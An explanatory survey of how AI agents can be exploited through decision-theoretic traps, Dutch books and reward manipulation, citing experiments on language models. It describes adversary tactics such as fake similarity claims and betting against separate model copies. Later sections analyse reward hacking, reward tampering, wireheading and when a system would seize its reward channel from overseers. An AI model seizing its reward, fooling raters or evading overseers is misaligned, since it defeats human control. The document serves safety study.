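Updateless decision theory extends the idea of committing in advance. An updateless agent keeps the commitments its earlier self would have wanted to make, even after learning facts that make them look bad. Suppose an honest predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, she asks the agent for $1. On heads, she pays it $10, but only if she predicts that it would have handed over the dollar on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50. After tails, an ordinary CDT or EDT agent sees no reason to give up a dollar, but an updateless agent pays. Its weakness is that anyone who could convince it, even falsely, that such a coin toss had taken place would get the dollar.

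Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) treats an agent's decision as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere. Two working calculators both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor who models an agent accurately is running something like the agent's decision procedure. An FDT agent asks which output would have the best results, counting its effects everywhere the procedure runs.

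FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because if the agent's decision procedure leads to taking one box, the predictor's model of it probably does too, so the million is there. It also recommends eating the banana and refusing XOR blackmail, because the gene and the termites do not depend on the agent's decision procedure. In the two-box money pump, whichever box the procedure picks will hold the debt, so an FDT agent does not play.

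Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a more conventional blackmailer, who starts a program that will cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only when she predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay. An FDT agent reasons that if its procedure led to refusal, she would hardly ever start the program. It refuses even after the threat has arrived, if she wrongly starts the program less than 0.1 per cent of the time, because refusing then loses less than $1,000 on average.

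Schwarz, who reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, finds this absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who could avoid ruin by paying $1 and will never face blackmail again. He argues that this person should clearly pay, since it is too late to avoid being blackmailed. His other main objection is that an FDT agent has to imagine that a mathematical function gave an output it does not give, and nobody has explained how to calculate probabilities on an impossible assumption. He would prefer a CDT agent with some pride, which would refuse blackmail because it would rather suffer than give in.

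Schwarz's case also suggests how to attack an FDT agent. Refusing to pay discourages blackmailers who want money, but an adversary who wanted to do harm could make the threat and carry it out anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory wins in every situation, because someone can always punish agents for the theory they use. Such punishment differs from a money pump if the victim cannot avoid it.

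### How training might instil a decision theory

An adversary would need to know which decision theory an AI system follows to use any of these tricks, and an overseer might want to choose that theory. Casper says the theory depends on the feedback the system learns from. In Newcomb's problem, a system that learns only from what happened would find that taking one box usually came with $1,000,000 and taking two usually came with $1,000, which would push it towards EDT. A system that also learns what would have happened had it acted otherwise will tend towards CDT, because each time it took one box, it would learn that taking both would have earned it another $1,000.

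He makes a similar distinction about timing. Many training methods credit an action only with the rewards that follow it, which produces agents that reconsider at every step. Crediting each action with the rewards of the whole episode, including earlier ones, would push the system towards updateless behaviour.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment that bears on the claim about feedback. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 32 versions of a game against a copy of itself. In one version, two stallholders each decide whether to hold or slash their prices. Each earns 1 point if both hold (cooperate) and nothing if both slash (defect). If only one slashes, that one earns 2 points and the other loses 1. CDT recommends defecting, because that earns an extra point whatever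 the copy does. EDT usually recommends cooperating, because the copy will probably make the same choice.

For each prompt, the model gave 16 answers. The researchers scored each answer by how well it did on average against the other 15, then reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose 90 per cent of the answers in a large group cooperate. Each cooperator scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, each defector scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and the average is 0.9. Training therefore makes defection more common, even though each answer would earn a point if all cooperated and nothing if all defected.

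After 70 rounds of this, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. The researchers also tested it on the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a multiple-choice benchmark on decision theory. Kimi switched from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT on 24 questions and switched the other way on 2, a net shift of about 32 per cent of its EDT-only answers. Only 3 of the 24 questions concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Others involved predictors or several parties, or were abstract, so the training had affected more than how Kimi played the game.

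This result does not fit Casper's claim as he states it. Kimi was scored only on the moves it actually made, with no information about what the other move would have earned, yet it shifted towards CDT. This seems to have happened because all 16 answers came from the same model, with the same probability of cooperating. Within a group, answers that cooperated did not meet more cooperation than answers that defected, so the scores contained no link between cooperating and meeting cooperation for the model to learn. A predictor who foresaw each individual answer would have created that link, and the same training could then have favoured EDT. The type of feedback may therefore matter less than whether the rest of the world responds to the system's individual choices or only to its general tendencies.

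The experiment supports Casper's broader idea that training can give a system a decision theory without much effect on its other abilities. A reply under the post reports that Kimi became only very slightly worse at the DTBench questions that have correct answers. But the researchers designed the training to produce the effect with little effort, and they say that developers are unlikely to use games so similar to this dilemma. Further training might easily reverse the change. Rewarding copies for their combined score, as a developer might do with a team of agents, would favour cooperation instead.

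### Does answering correctly mean acting correctly?

In 2023 Casper tested his dilemmas on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and reported the results in *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas*. GPT-4 immediately fell for XOR blackmail, and it also fell for a version of the smoking problem. It accepted a bad argument about two envelopes of money, in an answer that gave 24 divided by 100 as 6, and took a position on the Sleeping Beauty problem that leaves an agent open to a Dutch book.

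Casper was looking for failures, and some took several tries to find. GPT-4 got Newcomb's problem wrong only after a handful of attempts, and it answered a version with transparent boxes correctly twice before getting it wrong. His test therefore shows that someone who kept trying could get bad answers, but it doesn't measure how common they were.

By August 2026 the best models had become very good at such problems. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of DTBench's 407 capability questions correctly, missing about eight. Random guessing would score 40 per cent, according to the research group Epoch AI.

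These questions test whether a model can reason about predictors and copies. A high score makes it unlikely that someone could exploit the model through simple confusion, as Casper did with GPT-4. It does not show which decision theory the model follows, because the score leaves out questions on which the theories' supporters disagree, as these have no correct answer. A philosopher who believed in CDT could do very well on the test and still lose money in Oesterheld and Conitzer's game.

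Asking models about their own preferences is some help. In the Kimi experiment, the researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol which decision theory is correct, and each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. But a commenter suggested that models may only be giving people the answer they seem to want, since few people bring up FDT unless they like it. Kimi's answers also depended on the wording. After training, it answered 18 times out of 20 that cooperating with a copy is irrational. When the researchers asked instead whether LessWrong, a forum where FDT is popular, recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no all 20 times.

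A model may also endorse the right answer without following the reasoning behind it. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports an informal test in which seven leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem. The tester then reduced the $1,000,000 prize to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, one box is then worth about $991 on average and two are worth about $1,010, so taking two is the better choice under both EDT and FDT. DeepSeek worked this out and switched to two boxes, but Grok 4 still took one after calculating the same figures.

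*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested choices rather than opinions. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player was to them, from 0 to 100 per cent. Six, including Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity but never at higher levels, though there were only ten trials at each level. It is hard to think of a decision theory that would recommend cooperating with a fairly similar player and defecting against an exact copy.

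These were games described in text. But a model that operates tools acts by producing text, as a commenter on Casper's post pointed out, so a wrong choice in a realistic scenario could directly become a wrong action. Another commenter, on the Kimi post, asked for a benchmark of how models actually behave in such situations.

Kundu and colleagues' results also suggest an easier way to exploit these models than predicting them. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. An adversary might therefore get a model to cooperate just by claiming to resemble it, and then defect.

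## Weaknesses in belief: bets that lose whatever happens

An agent with a sound rule for making choices can still lose money if its probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose it gives a team a 60 per cent chance of winning a match and a 50 per cent chance of not winning. It would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the team wins, and 50 cents a fair price for one that pays $1 if the team doesn't. Anyone who sells the agent both tickets, a combination called a Dutch book, collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1 whatever the result.

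### De Finetti's theorem

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes agrees with all of them. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

If some distribution agrees with every stated probability, no combination of bets at those prices can win in every outcome. This half of the theorem is easy to see. Each bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so any combination of bets does too, while a combination that won in every outcome would have a positive expected profit. The other half of the theorem is that when no distribution fits, some combination of bets wins in every outcome.

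In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar use the theorem to measure incoherence. A bet of size b on an event with stated probability p costs b × p and pays b if the event happens. A negative b means selling the bet. Their measure is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee when the sizes of the bets, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1:

max over bets of [ min over outcomes of Σ b<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>) ]

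Here x<sub>i</sub> is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Their example concerns a share's return on a future trading day, measured in standard deviations. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one without overlapping, so its probability should have been 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each narrow range and sell a third of a unit on the wide one:

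Cost of the bets bought: (0.4000 + 0.3833) / 3 = 0.2611

Income from the bet sold: 0.8167 / 3 = 0.2722

Profit: 0.0111

If the return falls between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one narrow range and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise none of the bets pays. The bettor therefore makes about 0.011 per unit staked whatever the market does. The smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts consistent is the same size. It raises the two lower probabilities by 0.0111 each and reduces the highest by 0.0111, so that the two lower ones sum to the highest. The largest guaranteed profit always equals the smallest such adjustment.

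### Measured incoherence in language models

Andrews and Sarkar sampled 100 stock-days, each one share on one trading day in late 2025. They gave 15 models the share's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked for the probabilities of 14 events, such as the next day's return falling inside or outside a given range. Each question went to a separate session with no access to the others. Nobody traded against the models, so the "profits" only measure how inconsistent their answers were.

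The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, roughly a hundredfold difference. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened) ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent even though it is older and less capable than models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

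Even GPT-OSS-120B allowed a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1 per cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1 per cent on six. It gave the same answer on all five attempts 95 per cent of the time, so most of its incoherence was systematic.

Irrelevant details increased this model's incoherence, in some cases by a factor of about ten. Incoherence rose even when the person asking only mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70 per cent. It rose most when the person expressed optimism or offered an admittedly uninformed guess that the probability was about 70 per cent. An adversary who words the questions could therefore create some of the incoherence he wants to exploit.

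When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar effect with forecasts of political, economic and other events. They tested three models on 30 scenarios, each a set of related questions. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and probability rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

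The stronger models can evidently apply the rules of probability when they see their earlier answers. A bookmaker could prevent them from seeing those answers by placing each bet with a different copy of the model. The model's operator could respond by giving all the copies a shared record of the prices they had quoted. Memory protects an agent here much as it does in Thornley's policy for avoiding money pumps.

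### Will better models be coherent?

Larger models are more coherent on some tests. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) took questions with several mutually exclusive answers and asked models about each answer separately. The probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1. On average, the sum was off by 0.25 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and by 0.04 for one with 27 billion. But *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that, in all three model families it tested, larger models often did worse on implication, the rule that a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it.

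A model can be excellent at puzzles about rational choice and still give inconsistent answers. The decision-theory questions on which Claude Fable 5 scored 98 per cent come from one of three benchmarks by Cooper and colleagues. Another, ACCoRD, tests whether models' answers on conceptual issues are consistent, for example whether they ever rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. It scores models on 567 consistency constraints, which the researchers checked by hand. The best models are still well below perfect consistency, and Cooper and colleagues are very unsure when that will change.

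Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that part of the problem comes from training models to predict text. Suppose that half the writers in a collection assert a claim and half deny it. Those who assert it wrote 80 per cent of the formal passages, and those who deny it wrote 80 per cent of the informal ones. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80 per cent when the question is formal and 20 per cent when it is informal. Someone could ask informally and buy from the model, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. They could then ask formally, sell the ticket back for 80 cents, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data would not help, because the model already predicts the text correctly.

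Developers can add training that compares a model's answers to different questions. Dragonevskiy tried this on small models by training them against an adversary that bet on their inconsistencies. The guaranteed profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell about a hundredfold, but half the runs ended with the model giving uninformative answers. He fixed this by also rewarding the model for realistic probabilities. In a model with 7 billion parameters, incoherence was close to zero, but the model was also almost certain of most of its answers. Such certainty can make a model coherent even if its beliefs are unrealistic, just as a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150 per cent is perfectly coherent.

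Complete coherence is probably too much to expect of any system with many beliefs. Checking a large set of logically related probabilities for consistency is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the set grows. The difficulty also gives the agent some protection, because an adversary has to find an inconsistency before betting on it.

### How much a sure loss can cost

An agent's probabilities can be consistent at every moment but change incoherently over time. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a 60 per cent chance. It is about to read a weather report, which it thinks is equally likely to move its estimate to 70 per cent or to 30 per cent. It therefore expects its estimate to average 50 per cent after the report, even though it is 60 per cent now. An agent that updated correctly would never expect such a shift.

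A bookmaker can exploit the shift with three trades, each at a price that the agent considers fair:

- Before the report, he sells the agent a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, for $60.
- Also before the report, he pays the agent $50 for a promise to hand over whatever it will later consider such a ticket to be worth, which will be $70 or $30.
- After the report, he collects on that promise and spends the money on a $100 rain ticket from the agent.

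The agent now has $100. It holds one rain ticket and owes the bookmaker the payout on another, so the two cancel out whether or not it rains. It has lost $10, or 9.1 per cent of its starting wealth.

No set of bets could have cost it more. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, proved that the largest share of its wealth an agent can lose for certain in this way is

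D / (1 + D)

D is the largest difference, over all events, between the agent's present probability and the average probability it expects after the update. Here D is 0.1, which gives 0.1 / 1.1 = 9.1 per cent. Since D cannot exceed 1, one update can never cost an agent more than half its wealth. The bound assumes that the agent always keeps enough money to cover all it might owe on contracts it has sold. If the same 0.1 gap recurred at ten updates in a row, the agent would have 39 per cent of its money left.

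Reason and colleagues tested statistical prediction models rather than chatbots, and found that accuracy did not guarantee coherence. Some version of TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate on seven of eight datasets. On the classification datasets, TabPFN was at least ten times as incoherent as a method that was usually less accurate.

Language models update their beliefs much better when they have time to reason. Filbry and colleagues gave models the results of a series of experiments on fictional proteins and asked them to identify each protein. The models' probabilities soon departed from the correct ones when they answered without reasoning, but recent models came close when they could reason and the calculation was simple. When the calculation was too hard to do exactly, Gemini 2.5 Pro was accurate only if it could run code. Models that could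 not run code sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run.

### Sleeping Beauty

Memory loss can expose an agent to a Dutch book even if its probabilities seem reasonable each time it bets. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a volunteer to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. "Halfers" say she should still give heads a probability of 1/2, since she was going to wake up either way. "Thirders" say 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

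Casper describes a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers a halfer a bet that loses $13 on heads and wins $16 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × $16 − 0.5 × $13 = $1.50. Each time she wakes, he offers another bet that wins $11 on heads and loses $9 on tails. She values this one at 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $9 = $1, so she accepts every bet.

| | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
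|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$13 | +$11 | No bet | −$2 |
| Tails | +$16 | −$9 | −$9 | −$2 |

After tails, she makes the losing bet twice. If she follows CDT, she ignores the other day's bet, because accepting on one day doesn't cause her to accept on the other. A thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × $11 − 2/3 × $9 = −$2.33 and refuses it. A halfer who follows EDT treats her choice as evidence of what she does on the other day, so she expects 0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $18 = −$3.50 and also refuses.

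A different experiment leads followers of EDT, whether halfers or thirders, to accept bets that together lose whatever happens. The volunteer now always wakes on both days and forgets Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is black or white. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $22 if Tuesday's room is grey and loses $20 if it is the opposite colour. Whenever she wakes in a black or white room, the bookmaker offers a bet that loses $24 if Tuesday's room is grey and wins $9 if it is the opposite colour.

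She will see two such rooms if the coin came up "opposite" and only one if it came up "grey", so when she sees one, she gives "opposite" a probability of 2/3. She also reasons that if she accepts now, she will accept in any other such room, and so win $9 twice. The bet seems to be worth 2/3 × $18 − 1/3 × $24 = $4. But she loses $2 either way, because $22 − $24 and $9 + $9 − $20 both equal −$2. She mistakenly counts the extra awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings.

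A thirder who follows CDT escapes both traps, though she could still lose money to someone who predicts her choices. If she knew the bookmaker's plans, she could also decide on Sunday which bets to accept and keep to that decision, since it is obvious then that the full set loses.

The bookmaker needs a victim who forgets, and he must offer the bet at every awakening. Such forgetting would be hard to arrange in a person, but copies of a language model in separate chats share no memory. Casper suggests that training could make a system a halfer by rewarding correct guesses once per experiment, or a thirder by rewarding them once per awakening. Leading models seem to be thirders, judging by the informal test in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, so the first Dutch book would probably fail against them.

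### Infinite prizes and endless delay

In the St Petersburg game, a player starts with $2 and tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. Each heads doubles the money. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, a 1/8 chance of winning $8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite. An agent that maximises expected money would pay any finite price to play. If it paid $1,000, it would have a 511 in 512 chance of losing money.

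An agent is vulnerable to this game only if it values each extra dollar as much as the last, without limit, and believes that the other side can pay any prize. If the bank has only $1,048,576 (2<sup>20</sup> dollars), the first 20 possible outcomes each add $1 to the game's expected value and all the rest together add another $1, so the game is worth $21. It is worth the same to an agent with a bounded utility function that stops rising at $1,048,576. Giving less weight to later rewards does not reliably protect the agent, because an adversary can offer prizes that grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

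In a procrastination trap, an agent keeps putting off a reward because waiting always looks better. Suppose it has a store of 10 units of utility that doubles every day, but it loses 1 unit for each day it keeps the store. If it waits a day, it can have 20 units for a loss of 1, which is better than taking 10 now. The next day it can get 40 by waiting again, and so on. If it always expects another day, it never uses the store and loses 1 unit a day forever.

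Casper also describes a version with coin tosses. The player starts with $2 and may stop at any time. If each heads triples the winnings and a tails loses everything plus a small penalty, another toss always has a higher expected value than stopping. An agent that always chooses the higher expected value will keep tossing until it gets tails, so it is certain to lose.

An agent with a deadline would escape the storage trap because it would use the store on the last day. Bounded utility would also work. If units beyond the first 1,000 had no value to the agent, it would stop after the seventh doubling, because waiting longer would lose it another unit and gain it nothing. An agent could also compare whole plans and see that never using the store is worse than using it on any particular day. But no day is best, because the next is always better, so the agent would have to settle for a good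 enough result.

Casper suggests that common training methods could produce such a weakness, because they define the value of a situation as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If the rewards grow faster than the discount reduces them, that definition doesn't give a finite value.

### The two envelopes

Someone offers an agent two envelopes, each containing at least $8, and says that one contains twice as much as the other. The agent picks one and may switch before opening it. It calls the amount in its envelope X and reasons that the other holds 2X or X/2 with equal probability. The other envelope would then be worth

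½ × 2X + ½ × X/2 = 1.25X

on average. Since X is at least $8, switching seems to gain at least $2, and the agent pays $1 to switch. The same reasoning then tells it to pay $1 to switch back.

The mistake is to assume that the two possibilities are equally likely whatever X is. A proper prior, meaning an assignment of probabilities to the possible amounts that adds up to 1, makes this clear. Suppose the envelopes are equally likely to contain $8 and $16 or $16 and $32. An agent holding $8 would gain $8 by switching, one holding $16 would gain $4 on average, and one holding $32 would lose $16. The agent holds these amounts with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the average gain is

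¼ × $8 + ½ × $4 − ¼ × $16 = $0

No proper prior can make doubling and halving equally likely for every X, because such a prior would have to spread its probability evenly over infinitely many amounts. The prior must also have a finite average, or the problem becomes a kind of St Petersburg game.

The trap therefore catches an agent that refuses to assign probabilities to amounts it knows nothing about. Casper suggests that builders could encourage this refusal by teaching a system only frequentist statistics, which treats probabilities as long-run frequencies. But even that agent could escape by noticing that the two envelopes are interchangeable, so it has no reason to prefer the one it isn't holding. A capable system would probably notice this before paying many times.

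### Acting on a proof about oneself

The last kind of trap needs no bets, only an agent that reasons about its own behaviour in formal logic. Suppose the agent can take either $5 or $10, and its rule is to take any action that it has proved it will take. Because it knows this rule, it can prove "if there is a proof that I take the $5, then I take the $5". By Löb's theorem, a logical system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove X whenever it can prove "if X is provable, then X". The agent can therefore prove that it takes the $5, so it follows its rule and takes the $5.

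An adversary could show the agent this proof, or the agent might find it on its own. Checking the proof for errors would not help, because it has none. A similar proof would lead the agent to take the $10, so its choice depends on which proof it sees first.

The agent can escape by resolving to do something else whenever it finds a proof of what it will do. The argument's starting statement is then no longer true, so the proof fails. But an agent that does this can fall into another trap, called Troll Bridge. The agent can swim across a river for a utility of 0 or cross a bridge for a utility of 1. A troll who can read the agent's reasoning will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, leaving the agent with a utility below 0.

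Suppose the agent could prove that crossing would lead to an explosion. It would then cross only if its logic was inconsistent, so crossing would show that it had reasoned badly, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The agent has now proved that if it can prove crossing leads to an explosion, then crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so it swims. It does this even if the explosion would hardly hurt it and it had thought an explosion very unlikely.

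This trap works only if the agent assumes that anything it can prove follows from crossing would happen if it crossed. The agent escapes if it can estimate the results of an action separately from such proofs. Casper thinks teaching might be the best way to implant either weakness, but warns that the weakness might not last. Language models do not normally choose actions by searching for formal proofs about themselves, so neither trap is likely to work on them.

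## Control through rewards

An agent that refuses every losing bet still wants something, and anyone who controls what it wants may be able to steer it. Developers train many AI agents with reward, so reward looks like an obvious lever. It can play a part in four quite different situations:

- Bribery: someone offers a system reward for doing as they ask.
- Corruption: someone falsifies the rewards that a system learns from, so that training teaches it the wrong behaviour.
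- Reward hacking: a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the way its developers measure success.
- Reward tampering: a system takes over the process that produces its reward, for example by rewriting the scoring program.

People can use bribery and corruption to control a system. Through hacking and tampering, a system escapes their control.

Falsifying rewards can work on any system that is still learning. Suppose a system can do A, which deserves a reward of 1, or B, which deserves 0. An attacker who inserts a false reward of 10 for B 15 per cent of the time raises B's average reward to 1.5, so training favours B. If the training software limited every reward to between 0 and 1, the attacker would have to falsify more than half of the rewards for both actions. False rewards no longer change the system once it has stopped learning, though a bribe might still work, but only if the system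 wants reward.

### Wanting reward and being shaped by it

A system that reward has shaped need not know that reward exists, let alone want it.

A trainer might press a button that sends a robot a reward signal each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot might end up wanting a tidy room, the button press, or the signal itself, and it could behave the same way in training in each case. If it wants the button pressed, the trainer can get it to do other jobs by offering to press the button. If it wants the signal, the same offer will work until it finds a way to produce the signal without the trainer. But if it wants a tidy room, the offer gives it no reason to do other jobs. It may even try to avoid the reward, because more reward could change what it wants and leave the room untidy.

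Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, explains how builders could deliberately create a system that wants its reward button pressed. The system would be a brain-like AGI that plans ahead and learns which situations to value. The builders would connect its reward to a physical button, and a few presses could make it want more, much as a few doses can addict a person to a drug. By then, the system would have to understand the world fairly well and be able to see someone pressing the button. The builders would also need to weaken or remove any competing sources of reward, and to keep their promises so that the system trusted them.

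Byrnes expects that making a system want a button pressed will be much easier than making it want something abstract, such as to be helpful, because a button press is conspicuous and always comes just before the reward. A commenter objected that people addicted to a drug often want to stop wanting it, or want a better drug, so a capable system might end up with some stranger goal. Byrnes replied that addicts want to stop because they have other drives, which the builders would have removed from the system. He accepted that a system might come to want something similar to the button press, such as presses of other red buttons.

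Builders could also deliver reward without the system observing it. In Byrnes's example, the system sends an email, and its overseers pause it, score the email and restart it with the reward already applied. The system would then come to value sending good emails rather than the press of a reward button. Language-model training is similar, because the score changes the model's parameters without the model observing the score. High scores in training are therefore weak evidence that anyone could control a language model by offering it higher scores.

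### What a bribe could buy

Byrnes thinks a system that craved button presses could do a lot of useful work. Its overseer might give it an account with $100,000 and promise to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from that account. He would wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, while lawyers and accountants checked for lawbreaking and other tricks. The overseer would not need to understand how the system made the money.

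He could also offer to press the reward button in exchange for a plan to make more powerful systems safe. But experts disagree about what would work, so the system might earn the reward with a plan that was merely convincing. Two copies could compete for the reward, one proposing a plan and the other criticising it, but both would gain from working together to control the buttons. Byrnes calls the scheme a terrible plan because a sufficiently capable system would take the button and might kill anyone who could interfere with it.

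Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related point using the analogy of a hungry dog. The dog works for food only while it thinks that obeying is the best way to get some. If the trainer cannot see what the dog is doing, or if there is spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less obedient. People often cannot check the work they most want from advanced AI, such as safety research, which puts them in nearly the same position as a trainer who cannot see the dog.

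### Why bribes weaken as capability grows

Suppose that a system earns 1 unit of reward per step for complying, and has a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that it values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the previous step's. A lifetime of compliance is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99<sup>2</sup> + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

If the system seized the reward channel, it could give itself 10 units per step, for a total of 1,000. If a failed attempt yields no reward and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected reward from trying is 1,000p. Complying yields 100, so the system does better by complying when p is below 10 per cent and by trying to seize the channel when p is higher.

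As the system becomes more capable, its chance of success, p, rises, and so does the reward needed to keep it compliant. Overseers would have to give it 5 units per step when p is 50 per cent and 9 units when p is 90 per cent, which is nearly everything it could take.

Punishing failure raises the threshold. If a failed attempt were worth −1,000, the system would need a 55 per cent chance of success. But overseers who wanted to keep a valuable system running might put it back to work instead. If the system could still expect 50 units after a failed attempt, a 5.3 per cent chance would be enough.

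Making the system impatient can also help, but only if seizing the channel means giving up reward for a while. If the system first had to go 100 steps without reward, then with a discount factor of 0.99 seizing the channel would be worth 0.99<sup>100</sup> × 1,000 ≈ 366, and the threshold would rise to 27 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would be worth so little that no chance of success would justify the wait. However, a system that could prepare in secret while collecting its usual reward would give up nothing, so the threshold would stay at 10 per cent with either discount factor.

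Overseers could instead try to limit how much reward the system seeks. Byrnes quotes a proposal from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* for "cryptographic reward tokens", secret numbers that the system values and cannot produce. The overseers would store the tokens where they could destroy them quickly. The first token would provide 99 per cent of all the utility the system could ever have, the second 99 per cent of the remainder, and so on.

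Suppose that the maximum utility is 100, of which the first token provides 99 and the second 0.99. Suppose also that cooperating carries a 1 per cent risk of losing each token, and rebelling carries a 2 per cent risk of losing the next one. A system that rebels can expect at most 0.98 × 99 + 1 = 98.02, even if it is certain to get every later token. A system that cooperates can expect 0.99 × 99 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.99 from the first two tokens alone, so it has almost nothing to gain from a larger supply.

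Bostrom himself points out that the system may not trust its overseers. They might change their minds, fail to notice that it had done its job, or become unable to deliver the reward. If it judged those risks to be greater than the risk of rebelling, it would rebel. Byrnes adds that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact utility function of this kind, and considers the tokens only slightly better than a button on a wall.

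### Wireheading and tampering

An agent is wireheading when it stimulates its own reward signal and neglects what the signal was supposed to measure. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined an agent with a "delusion box", which let the agent replace its observations with any others it chose. They argued that an agent built to maximise reward would use the box, because a faked observation of high reward would count as much as a real one.

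Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the rule that assigns rewards from tampering with the information the rule uses. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every minute its camera shows no dirt could change the rule to award a thousand points a minute, or it could cover the camera. They use cause-and-effect diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to do either, and propose designs that remove the incentive.

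One design has the agent judge every plan by its current reward rule. Points that a future rule would award don't count under the current one, so the robot gains nothing by rewriting the rule. Another design bases reward on what the agent believes about the room, so covering the camera does not help a robot that knows the floor is still dirty. These designs apply to agents whose builders can specify how they plan, which is much harder to do with a large neural network. An agent that judges plans by its current rule might also try to stop its owners from correcting that rule.

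Letting a dangerous system wirehead, or seize control of its own reward, would be a safe way to stop it only if the system cared about nothing beyond the next few moments. Otherwise, it would still have reason to protect its future supply of reward. Byrnes expects such a system to treat people as a threat, since they could destroy its reward button.

### A system as the adversary of its own reward model

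Developers cannot ask a person to score every answer a language model gives in training, so they usually collect people's judgements on a sample of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that this makes the main system an adversary of the network that is supposed to guide it. Suppose a sound answer deserves 8 points and gets 8, while a long, confident and mistaken one deserves 3 and gets 9. The training algorithm searches for whatever the reward model scores highest, so it will favour the mistaken answer. It finds such errors even if the system doesn't intend to exploit them.

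The reward model, like KataGo when it was attacked, does not learn by itself from being exploited. Developers can keep collecting human judgements and updating it, but FAR.AI warns that the main system may find new flaws faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too.

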